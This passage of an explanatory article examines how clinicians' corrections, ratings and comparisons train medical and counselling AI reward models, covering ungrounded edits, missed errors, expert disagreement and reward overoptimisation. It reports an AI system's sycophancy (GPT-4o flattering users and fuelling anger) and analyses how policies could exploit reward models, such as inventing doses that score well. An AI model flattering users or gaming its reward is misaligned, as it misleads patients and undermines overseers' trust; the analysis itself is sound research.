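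2. A much stronger model, GPT-5.5, edited the draft until its medical content matched the summary that the patient's clinician had really written.
3. GPT-5.5 then changed the layout, abbreviations and sentence style to match the clinician's.
4. GPT-5.5, now acting as a tagger, compared the draft with the final text and classified every atomic edit.
5. A filter reverted the unwanted edits by removing what they had added, restoring what they had deleted and putting back the original wording.
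6. Each small model trained by imitation on the resulting texts.

Nurse practitioners with hospital experience checked 25 of the simulated edits. They judged all 25 reasonable, and found that 21 agreed with the clinician's own summary and that the other four didn't change medical content.

Training on the unfiltered edits made the models' summaries more similar to clinicians' summaries but less true to the record. Jeong and colleagues measured similarity with MEDCON, which compares the medical terms in two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured accuracy with a 1-to-5 item from PDSQI-9, a scoring instrument for clinical summaries. Qwen's similarity score rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while its accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94. Llama's accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95, and Gemma's, which was already poor, fell from 2.32 to 2.14.

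The filter kept nearly all of the gain and undid most of the damage. Jeong and colleagues also tried reverting only a random part of the ungrounded edits in Qwen's training data, with these results (the paper gives the accuracy scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table converts them back):

| Training data for Qwen | Likeness to clinicians' summaries (0 to 1) | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
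| No training | 0.253 | 3.39 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 1.94 |
| 30% of ungrounded edits reverted | 0.382 | 2.21 |
| 50% reverted | 0.372 | 2.40 |
| 75% reverted | 0.376 | 2.72 |
| 100% reverted | 0.371 | 3.32 |

The likeness score barely changes from the second row to the last, so ungrounded edits contributed almost nothing to it, but they account for most of the lost accuracy. Even an imperfect filter is worth having, as Jeong and colleagues infer from the steady improvement. However, removing the last quarter of the ungrounded edits accounts for over 40% of the recovered accuracy, so a filter that misses a quarter of them loses a large part of the benefit.

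The filter is imperfect. The tagger agreed with clinicians on whether an edit was grounded in 75% to 80% of sampled cases, depending on which model had written the draft. It agreed with nurse practitioners on whether an edit was global or personal in 13 of 25 cases, which is about chance, since the sample held about equal numbers of each. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead of GPT-5.5, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85. The edits may have been easier for GPT-5.5 to sort because it had also written them.

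A stricter filter that also reverted personal edits gave Qwen and Llama their best scores for faithfulness to the record but a smaller gain in likeness. Some of the edits it removed as personal were probably useful.

As a final check, nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions and judged which were better supported by the record. Three of them rated each comparison.

| Training data | Trained model better | Equal | Untrained model better |
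|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits reverted | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits reverted | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The untrained model was better grounded than the model trained on raw edits in 80% of cases, while the model trained on grounded edits was as good or better in 90%. Most of that 90% is ties, and Jeong and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie whenever the three raters gave three different answers, which happened in 3 of the 30 comparisons. Ten admissions is also a very small sample. If you flipped a fair coin ten times, it would land on a side chosen beforehand at least eight times in about one of every 18 attempts. The automatic scores cover many more admissions, so they are better evidence that raw edits do harm, and the nurse practitioners' ratings are consistent with them.

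The harm may differ in size in a real clinic, because the simulated editor was extremely thorough. GPT-5.5 was told to keep the length similar, but its edits expanded Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305. Llama's data contain about 25 atomic edits per summary, and the tagger marked about 28% of them, or seven per summary, as ungrounded, but about half of the real notes seem to have had no ungrounded edits. Accuracy still fell by about 0.7 points in the row with 75% reverted, which is probably closer to real conditions. MIMIC-III also lacks some of the notes that clinicians had, so some edits may only look ungrounded.

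Asking clinicians to write from scratch apparently doesn't help. Jeong and colleagues also trained the three models on the clinicians' original summaries, and all of them became less faithful to the record on every measure. Clinicians draw on what they know whether or not they have a draft in front of them, so demonstrations have the same fault as corrections.

### Would a reward model inherit the fault?

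Jeong and colleagues trained by imitation only, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether the fault would survive in the full loop. There are good reasons to expect that it would, and that it could get worse.

Suppose the nurse's version states a recent dose and the draft doesn't. The reward model receives the patient's message and the two texts, and training raises the score of her version relative to the draft's. The model can't check the dose because the patient's message doesn't include it. It can instead learn to give higher scores to replies that state a specific dose, in which case an invented dose scores as well as a real one.

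Imitation at least copies such details only about as often as they occur in the edited texts. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that scores best overall is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

so every bonus in the reward multiplies the odds of the texts that earn it. Say the reference model invents a dose in 5% of its replies, and the reward model gives those replies 0.3 points more than otherwise similar ones. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and the policy ends up inventing a dose in 51% of its replies. A bonus of 0.5 points would make it 89%.

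Clinicians also delete things that a model has made up, which puts the unsupported statement in the losing text. Enough of these pairs might teach a reward model to penalise anything the input doesn't support. But from the input alone, a true detail that the nurse adds looks the same as a false one that she deletes, since the message supports neither. The reward model would get contradictory evidence, and the result would depend on which kind of edit was more frequent. In the simulated summaries, additions of missing content made up 23% to 32% of the editing operations and corrections of factual errors 15% to 17%. The comparison is loose because many of those additions were grounded, but it doesn't suggest that the reward model would learn to penalise unsupported statements.

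Engineers could respond in several ways, none of which Jeong and colleagues tested:

- They could revert the ungrounded edits before forming the preference pair, so that the winning text contains only what the input supports. This is the natural extension of the filter, and it would have the same errors.
- They could add comparisons between two of the policy's own drafts. Both come from the same input, so outside knowledge can't systematically mark the winner. A nurse who knows the real dose might still prefer the draft that happened to guess it.
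- They could show the reward model what the nurse knew, including her notes from the phone call. It would then also need examples with wrong doses, because the ones she adds are nearly all correct. If a correct dose earned one point and a wrong one cost four, guessing would pay only when the policy was right more than 80% of the time.

The usual test of a reward model would not reveal the problem. Engineers normally hold back some pairs and count how often the reward model scores the preferred text higher, but the held-back edits contain the same phone calls. Jeong and colleagues warn of a related problem with measures such as MEDCON. Even after they removed unsupported claims from the clinicians' summaries, similarity to those summaries rose while faithfulness to the record fell. A reward model that predicts clinicians' edits well also measures similarity, so a clinic would have to check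 separately whether the input supports each statement in the highest-scoring texts.

### Errors that nobody corrects

The opposite mistake happens when the coach leaves an error in place and the engineers take her silence for approval. Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors leave errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area received 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians dealt inadequately with the errors. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that all but one of the 20 sent at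 least one faulty reply.

At these rates, the absence of a correction provides very little information. Before physician review, 4 of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. If physicians miss 70% of the errors and never introduce errors into sound drafts, 17% of the drafts that get through without an adequate correction are still faulty. Counting all of those drafts as approved is hardly better than counting every draft as approved.

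The study was a simulation in one hospital system, and the physicians knew that no patient would be hurt. Drafts in live use may also contain fewer errors. Clinicians in the live pilots edited nearly every draft before sending it, but a clinician can edit a draft without finding its worst error. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so clinicians could edit heavily just by cutting.

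Anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to its starting point, probably plays a part. A nurse who writes her own reply has to ask what the patient needs, but a nurse editing a draft can slip into asking whether it reads well. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which GPT's replies scored significantly higher than real doctors' for empathy and readability, with no significant difference in accuracy, so a reviewer can't judge much about a draft's accuracy from how well it reads. Omissions are even harder to catch, as *For the record* warned. To separate anchoring from haste, a researcher would have to let the same clinicians answer some messages without a draft and see whether they avoid the errors they miss when editing drafts.

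Sometimes a draft has no edits because no expert judged it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed audit logs for 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that received no reply, and the professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. The drafts for unanswered messages have no edits only because nobody needed to answer, so an engineer who assumed that unedited drafts had no faults would fill the training data with texts that perhaps no one had opened.

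The damage from a missed error depends on how engineers interpret the edit. Suppose the nurse rewrites the greeting but overlooks a dangerous dose. If engineers train a model to imitate her edited version or infer her hidden goal from it, they treat the dose as something she wanted, just as they would a clumsy greeting she left unchanged. Preference pairs have an advantage here because both versions contain the dose, so its effect roughly cancels out and the reward model learns nothing about it directly. But if engineers also record unchanged passages or unedited drafts as positive examples, the reward model learns to score the dangerous dose highly.

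A clinic can copy Biro's design to measure how reliably its nurse's lack of edits indicates that a draft is correct. It would plant known errors in a few drafts, use software to stop those drafts from reaching patients, and count how many errors she catches. If she catches nine out of ten wrong drug names but three out of ten missing insulin warnings, engineers could treat an unedited drug name as weak approval and infer nothing when she doesn't add a warning. She could also answer a random sample of messages without seeing a draft. This would take more of her time, but it is the only one of these measures that would expose errors nobody thought to plant.

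### When models vote on a physician's correction

If experts miss errors, a designer may want a way to check the experts. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this in *MedPRMBench*, which studies process reward models. These models score each step of a chain of reasoning, not only the final answer. Scoring each step matters in medicine because a chain can reach the right diagnosis using a laboratory result that the model invented, as in one of the paper's examples.

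To get labelled examples, Zheng and colleagues took questions from seven medical question sets, some with expert reasoning and some with model-generated reasoning. Language models then inserted errors of 14 types, such as deleting a safety check, altering a number or ignoring the patient's circumstances. Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the 14,982 resulting candidates, and a second physician checked nearly all of the reviews. A physician who disagreed with the machine's account of the errors could correct it, but the correction took effect only if at least two of three language models supported it. In 1,600 cases, almost 11% of the total, the correction lacked that support, and the researchers dropped the question.

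The models could therefore cause a case to be dropped, but they could not replace the physician's label with their own. Replacing it would have been much worse, because the reward model would then have been trained on the models' labels as if they were the physician's. Dropping a case leaves a gap in the data but doesn't add a false label.

The argument for the veto is that it makes the labels more consistent. Physicians make slips, especially over thousands of reasoning steps, and a reward model trained on slips learns them. Physician review as a whole improved the reward model. Over three training runs with each kind of data, the model trained on reviewed labels found 76.7% of the erroneous steps, against 70.1% without review, and the share of error-free chains in which it wrongly flagged an error fell from 5.6% to 2.1%. However, the test labels had gone through the same review and vote,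 so some of the improvement may come from learning the reviewers' conventions. The experiment also removed the whole review, so it doesn't show what the vote added to the physicians' work, which one would need to know to justify overruling them.

A veto can discard right corrections along with wrong ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that 90% of the physicians' corrections are right and that each model independently supports a right correction 80% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. The vote then passes 90% of the right corrections and 22% of the wrong ones. The surviving labels are 97% correct, but more than half of the discarded corrections were right. For a rare drug interaction that most models get wrong, each model might support a right correction only 30% of the time, and the vote would discard 78% of the right corrections. Real models also learn from much the same texts,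 so their errors coincide more often than those of independent models.

The veto removes physicians' slips at random, but it selectively removes the corrections that models rate as implausible, including those where a physician has most to teach them. It also makes the remaining test easier for language models, since at least two models could accept each physician's correction in it. Disagreement with the models doesn't show that a physician was careless. When two physicians independently labelled the same steps, they agreed on 84.7% of them.

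The reward model trained on this data has weaknesses similar to those of human reviewers. It detected 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers, but only 68.8% of those with missed safety checks and 53.4% of those with missing prerequisites. The last two are errors of omission, like the absent insulin warning. Zheng and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size with and without chains that contained missed safety checks. Including those chains raised detection of such errors by 20 points and false alarms on error-free chains by 1.6 points. So if the vote discarded many corrections about safety checks, it removed some of the most useful data in the set.

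Two other results suggest caution about using such a model as a reward. Zheng and colleagues matched erroneous and correct steps for length and position, then gave a simple classifier single steps without the question or the rest of the chain. It could still tell an erroneous step from a correct one about 75% of the time. Some of the signal is therefore in the wording of the individual step, and a reward model could learn it without checking the medicine. They also had the reward model choose the best of 64 answers to medical examination questions. In five of six trials, it did worse than taking the most common answer, by up to 5.7 percentage points. Using its scores only to weight the votes improved results by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

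The effect of the veto itself would be easy to measure. Zheng and colleagues say that their release keeps the physicians' first annotations, the models' votes and the reasons for each exclusion. A few physicians who had not seen the votes could judge a sample of the 1,600 rejected cases and count how often a correct annotation had been excluded. A clinic that adopted the same scheme could go further and send every rejected correction to a second nurse, so that the models' votes would determine only which cases are reviewed again.

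## Are professionals better teachers than crowd raters, and do they agree?

Crowd workers are cheaper than nurses, and patients would rate the replies for free. A nurse is worth the extra money if she notices faults that lay people miss. It also matters whether other nurses would correct the same faults, because otherwise a reward model trained on several nurses' corrections gets contradictory data. The relevant studies collected ratings and comparisons rather than corrections, so they are indirect evidence about coaching. Still, nurses who rate a draft differently would probably edit it differently too.

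### What lay raters miss

A reply to someone in distress can feel kind and still do harm. Suppose a woman writes that her sister forgot her birthday out of spite. A reply might comfort her, suggest another explanation, or agree about the spite. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) call these Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. They single out endorsement as a risk because it could strengthen a distressing belief, but they did not follow anyone to see whether it does.

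In one study, the language model GPT-5.6 replied to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist, and two other language models scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing than no role did, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. But the friend endorsed more (+0.21) and reframed slightly less (−0.08), while the therapist endorsed less (−0.10) and reframed more (+0.22).

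Two annotators from a university's professional counselling programme then coded 60 of the replies. Ninety-four lay adults rated those 60 and 30 others, with about three raters per reply. In the first three rows below, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between individual lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
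| Agreement between the lay average and the expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Share of expert-confirmed cases that a lay majority found | 86% | 67% | 60% |

One expert is a far more consistent judge of comfort and reframing than one lay person. The experts agreed only moderately on endorsement, and with so few replies their true agreement could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The last row covers only behaviours that both experts marked. These should be the clearest ones, yet the lay majority still missed 12 of the 30 endorsements.

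Lay raters also found the three kinds of reply about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the model without a role 2.73. A reward model trained on these ratings would score the therapist's and the friend's replies about the same, so it would not discourage endorsement. The result doesn't show that experts would have preferred the therapist, because they coded behaviours and not overall helpfulness. The friend and the therapist also differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so lay raters may have found their replies equally helpful partly because they were fairly similar.

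A crowd can make up for inconsistency with numbers. If k raters with reliability ρ average their scores, the reliability of the average is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

By this formula, it would take 11 lay raters to match one expert's consistency on soothing, and 8 to match it on endorsement. But averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. If most lay people overlook the same endorsement, a larger crowd will overlook it more reliably. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often already judge better than non-expert raters, so only training data with the highest-quality annotation can improve them further.

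### When users' approval becomes part of the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals with different weights, and the update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

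A small calculation shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs ratings put the flattering reply 2 points ahead. If the thumbs ratings are added with a weight of 0.4, the honest reply wins by 0.2 points. With a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points, although the main signal hasn't changed.

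Experienced designers of the model's behaviour talked to it before the release. Some said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none that could block a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the designers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

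This evidence comes from a company's early account of its own failure, not from an experiment. The update also changed the model's memory and training data, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The testers were model designers, not clinicians. Even so, these trained judges noticed a problem that users missed, and they lost the argument partly because they couldn't say what it was. Corrections might have helped, since rewriting a few of the replies they disliked would have shown which sentences bothered them.

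### Professional principles, machine labels

A developer who needs a lot of professional judgement may get a language model to imitate it. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) present a dataset of about 36,000 preference pairs as aligned with psychotherapists' preferences. Professors of social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles for a good reply to a client, such as empathy, safety and support for the client's autonomy. Language models then wrote four replies to each of some 26,000 client messages, and GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. Two replies formed a preference pair if their average scores differed by at least one point.

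GPT-4o supplied all of the labels, and two therapists hired through a freelancing site checked 200 pairs. The therapists agreed with each other on 174 pairs (87%). One agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170.

A reward model trained on the dataset picked GPT-4o's preferred reply in about 98% of the test pairs, compared with 58% to 87% for three general-purpose reward models. The therapists agreed with the labels, and with each other, much less often, so the reward model probably learned some of GPT-4o's scoring habits. Zhang and colleagues then used the reward model to train a policy. The policy generated eight replies to each message, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy was trained on those pairs with DPO. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained policy's replies to its own 87% of the time, or 77% when the replies had to be similar in length.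 These win rates show that the policy learned to follow the principles as GPT-4o interprets them. If that interpretation differs from what therapists want, using GPT-4o as the judge would hide the difference.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

The two therapists' 87% came from pairs that GPT-4o had already separated easily. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists had a harder task. They rated 360 replies by four language models to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other problems. After a 90-minute session discussing the scales and practising on examples, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

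Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = V(replies) / (V(replies) + V(raters) + V(rest)),

where V(replies) is the variance due to real differences between the replies, V(raters) the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V(rest) everything else, including each rater's particular reaction to each reply. An ICC of 1 would mean that a score depends only on the reply. By a common convention, anything under 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' values ran from 0.087, for whether the reply was clear about the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening.

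Interviews afterwards suggested why the psychiatrists disagreed. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was lenient with replies that couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure because the reader might close the chat and never try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and context, and gave a high mark for boundaries only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so C gave 332 of the 360 a 2 on boundaries. A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. Of the 170 replies that A scored 4 on boundaries, C scored 163 as 2.

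The psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes would be most dangerous. Each psychiatrist's score differed from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores by an average of 0.60 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder. The difference between suicide and attention-deficit disorder is probably real, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26, but it is small on a five-point scale.

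In one respect, the low ICCs overstate the problem for a reward model, because this version of the ICC treats a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If A gave every reply exactly one point more than C, they would rank the replies identically, but the gap would still lower the ICC. It wouldn't affect preference pairs, because each pair comes from one person. The ICC doesn't measure how often two psychiatrists would rank the same two replies in opposite orders, which is the disagreement that matters for pairs.

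The harm scores are also hard to interpret. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but they take C's averages of 4.73 for severity of harm and 4.78 for likelihood of harm as signs that C saw more danger than the others. If 5 means best here too, C thought almost all the replies were harmless, and the other two gave scores nearly as high. The replies would then differ so little in harmfulness that the ICC would be low even if the psychiatrists rarely disagreed by much.

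Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better measurement would not remove it. The evidence is strong for boundaries, because C stated a rule and the scores fit it. For the other factors, the evidence is three people's explanations of their ratings after the fact, and people can coherently explain scores they would not repeat. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the study can't separate differences of philosophy from inconsistency. Ordinary users can be substantially inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their comparisons of chatbot replies after three days. They chose the same reply 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time if they had called it slightly better.

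### Do narrower questions and clearer rubrics produce agreement?

A second group of clinicians agreed far better on much the same subject. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, an open-source method for checking how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, three to a conversation, on five points:

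- whether the chatbot detected the risk
- whether it asked directly about safety
- whether it guided the user to human help
- whether it was supportive
- whether it respected the limits of an AI

They rated these by filling in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot gave a valid 24/7 crisis resource. Their answers determined one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

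Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement to expect by chance:

α = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance).

Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings in 229 of 1,350 cases, or 17%. If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have differed in about 72%. This gives α = 1 − 0.17/0.72, or about 0.77 with unrounded inputs. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system may be deployed, so this result falls between the two. The most common disagreement was also the most extreme, with one clinician choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm" in 63 of the 229 cases. The form makes such splits likely because a single harmful item determines the rating.

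The form is an obvious explanation for the higher agreement, but the studies also differ in other ways. The VERA-MH clinicians trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. All six worked for Spring Health, which also employed the researchers. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' shared culture and rules about risk may have inflated the agreement. They did not test the form with outside clinicians or without the training.

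Other evidence suggests that narrow questions are not enough to make professionals agree. HealthBench is a large collection of medical conversations in which physicians judged whether or not a model's reply met a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all judgements were "yes", random answers in the same proportions would have differed only 35% of the time. The formula above therefore gives an α of about 0.36, less than half of VERA-MH's figure.

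Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why the physicians disagreed. The criterion being applied explained 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, and the measured features of its wording explained about 1%. Missing or ambiguous information had a clearer effect. Physicians split on 28.0% of the cases in which the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% of cases without any uncertainty and 13.4% of cases in which the facts were complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. Still, missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

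Experts may disagree because a message leaves out facts. The insulin message gives no time for the last injection, so one nurse may assume the man injected at noon and another that he forgot. One of Jafari's psychiatrists similarly said that each rater has to imagine who will receive the reply and may imagine someone different. A clinic can reduce this sort of disagreement by showing its nurses more of the record, provided that the model sees it too, so that their edits don't rely on facts it lacks.

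Narrowing a question can even reduce agreement. In *CQA-EVAL* (2025), Bologna, Pan and colleagues had six physicians judge 300 answers to patients' questions, both as whole answers and sentence by sentence. Agreement about correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences. Agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the sentences around it. Agreement about whether the answer communicated risks, the question closest to the missing insulin warning, was low either way, at 0.24 for whole answers and 0.27 or 0.43 for sentences, depending on how Bologna and colleagues combined the ratings. Rating individual sentences also can't directly capture a missing warning, because there is no sentence to rate.

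The best explanation for VERA-MH's result is its form, which combines narrow questions with rules that decide the contested cases in advance. Psychiatrists A and C disagreed about whether a chatbot must say it is an AI. The VERA-MH rubric classifies a failure to say so as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. Clinicians who apply that rule will give the same rating, whatever they think of the rule. A language model that used the same form matched the clinicians' majority ratings with an α of 0.81, which also suggests that much of the rating is rule-following rather than judgement. Caban warns that agreement is not validity, since raters can agree on a distorted measurement. If the disclosure rule is wrong, the ratings will consistently contain the same mistake, and a reward model trained on them will learn it.

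### An average that nobody would write

Suppose the experts at a counselling service are split equally between two schools of thought. A man writes that since he lost his job he can't see the point of anything. Experts from one school prefer an urgent reply, with a question about suicide, a crisis number and an instruction to call now. Those from the other prefer an exploratory reply, with a question about what the job meant to him, to keep him talking. A third, bland reply contains an expression of sympathy and a statement that support is available. The experts score all three replies from 0 to 10.

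| Reply | Urgent school | Exploratory school | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Exploratory | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Bland | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A reward model that learns the average gives the bland reply its highest score, although no expert in either school would send it. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging in general, saying that the result reflects no individual expert's judgement. But the average does not always favour a compromise. It does here because both schools give the bland reply more than 5. Psychiatrist B, who thought a generic reply could drive people away, might have given it a 2, and then the other two replies would tie for first place.

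Averaging over more experts doesn't resolve their disagreement either. By the formula for pooled ratings, it would take 42 psychiatrists like Jafari's to raise the reliability of the average score for boundaries to 0.80. A second panel of 42 would produce similar averages, but both sets would still be compromises between people who want different things.

Comparisons combine opinions differently. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study reward models trained without information about how the people giving feedback differ. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. In the example, each reply wins half of its comparisons, so all three tie. Adding a clumsy version of the bland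 reply, which both schools rank just below the original, puts the original first. It now wins two thirds of its comparisons, while the urgent and exploratory replies still win half of theirs.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly each school prefers its choice, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of the options from comparisons alone.

Corrections would change the outcome again, though this is an inference from how edit pairs work and none of these studies tested it. Experts from one school would rewrite the bland draft as an urgent reply, and experts from the other as an exploratory one, so the bland draft would lose every pair. That is useful information that the averages and comparisons lacked. But a reward model generalises from features of the text. It might learn from the urgent school's edits that crisis instructions raise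 the score and from the exploratory school's that open questions do, and then give its highest score to a reply with both. Both schools would object to that reply, the urgent one because the questions delay the call and the exploratory one because the instructions end the conversation. The data would reveal the mistake only if the experts also corrected the new policy's drafts. They would then delete the half they dislike, and the reward model could learn that the two shouldn't be combined.

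Edits also give more weight to strict coaches. If psychiatrist C corrected the replies instead of rating them, C would presumably add a reminder about AI to most of those 332. Psychiatrist A would leave the same replies alone, and an unedited draft gives a reward model no training signal. The edit pairs would then include hundreds of examples favoring the reminder and almost none opposing it. To record A's opinion, engineers would have to show A some of C's edited versions alongside the originals and ask which are better.

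### Four remedies

**Narrower criteria** work best for questions of fact. A and C would surely agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, so a service could score that separately from warmth or safety. They would then disagree about how many points the statement should earn. This is progress when someone chooses the number openly, but an engineer who weights every criterion equally has made the choice without noticing.

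**Adjudication** means that the experts discuss a case until they agree on one answer. It works for slips and missing facts, which another expert can point out. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it can resolve differences of philosophy, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position and long discussion may produce conformity instead of better judgement. Those are good reasons not to call the result the truth, but weaker reasons not to adjudicate, since a counselling service has to send the man one reply and its staff presumably already follow some common rules. The service can adopt the urgent reply as its policy, record that a minority objected, and train on that reply.

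**Predicted distributions** keep the disagreement in the reward model's output. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a mean μ and a spread σ for each reply, with the loss

L = −log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

when someone prefers reply a to reply b. Here Φ turns the gap into a probability, much as σ(z) does in the Bradley-Terry model. The spread stands for expert disagreement and other hidden differences, so it remains however much data the engineers collect. An ensemble's spread is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which more corrections would reduce.

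They tested the idea on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which standard each rater had used. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are messages designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. A second version of their method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, did worse when they ranked replies by its average score, preferring the harmful reply on 32%. When they instead ranked replies by a very low estimate from the predicted distribution, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68% to 66%.

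In the counselling example, the same caution would backfire. The urgent and exploratory replies each have a worst score of 0 and the bland reply has a worst score of 6, so a policy trained to avoid low scores would write the bland reply every time. Avoiding low scores makes sense when one group of raters is flagging real danger and the alternative is a harmless refusal, but less sense when a bland reply is itself a risk. Jafari and colleagues suggest using disagreement as a signal to involve a human or make the system more conservative. Of these two options, only handing the message to a human would avoid giving the man who lost his job the bland reply.

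**Training one reward per expert**, or per school, avoids averaging across them. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they rate anything, so that engineers know which labels belong together. A crisis line could then train on the urgent school's reward, and a long-term counselling service on the exploratory school's. The choice is harder for a general-purpose chatbot because its developers can't tell in advance which users will be in danger. Jafari and colleagues regard switching between approaches during a conversation as an open problem.

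Separate rewards also need more data, since each learns from only part of the corrections. *PrefMoE* (2026) tests a compromise on simulated control tasks, using a reward model with several sub-models and a router that sets how much each one contributes. When the number of annotators grew from 10 to 100 but the total number of preference pairs stayed the same, its results barely changed, while those of a model with a single shared encoder fell sharply. But those tasks have a standard success score, so the researchers could check which reward model worked better. The counselling service has no such score, and it would still have to decide which school's reply to send.

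## What goes wrong when a model is optimised against a learned reward?

Training a policy against a learned reward model can make the policy's replies worse, even if a clinic has decided whose corrections to trust, removed the ungrounded edits and fitted a reward model that ranks nine out of ten held-out pairs correctly.

Even on texts like its training data, where its scores are most reliable, the reward model overrates some replies and underrates others. Most of these errors would cancel out if engineers used it only to estimate their average quality. But reinforcement learning makes the highest-scoring replies more probable, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

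Suppose the quality of replies has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model's error also has a standard deviation of 1 point and is unrelated to quality. The software generates 100 replies and sends the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. On average, that reply scores about 3.5 points above the mean, but only about 1.8 of those points reflect better quality, and the rest are reward model error.

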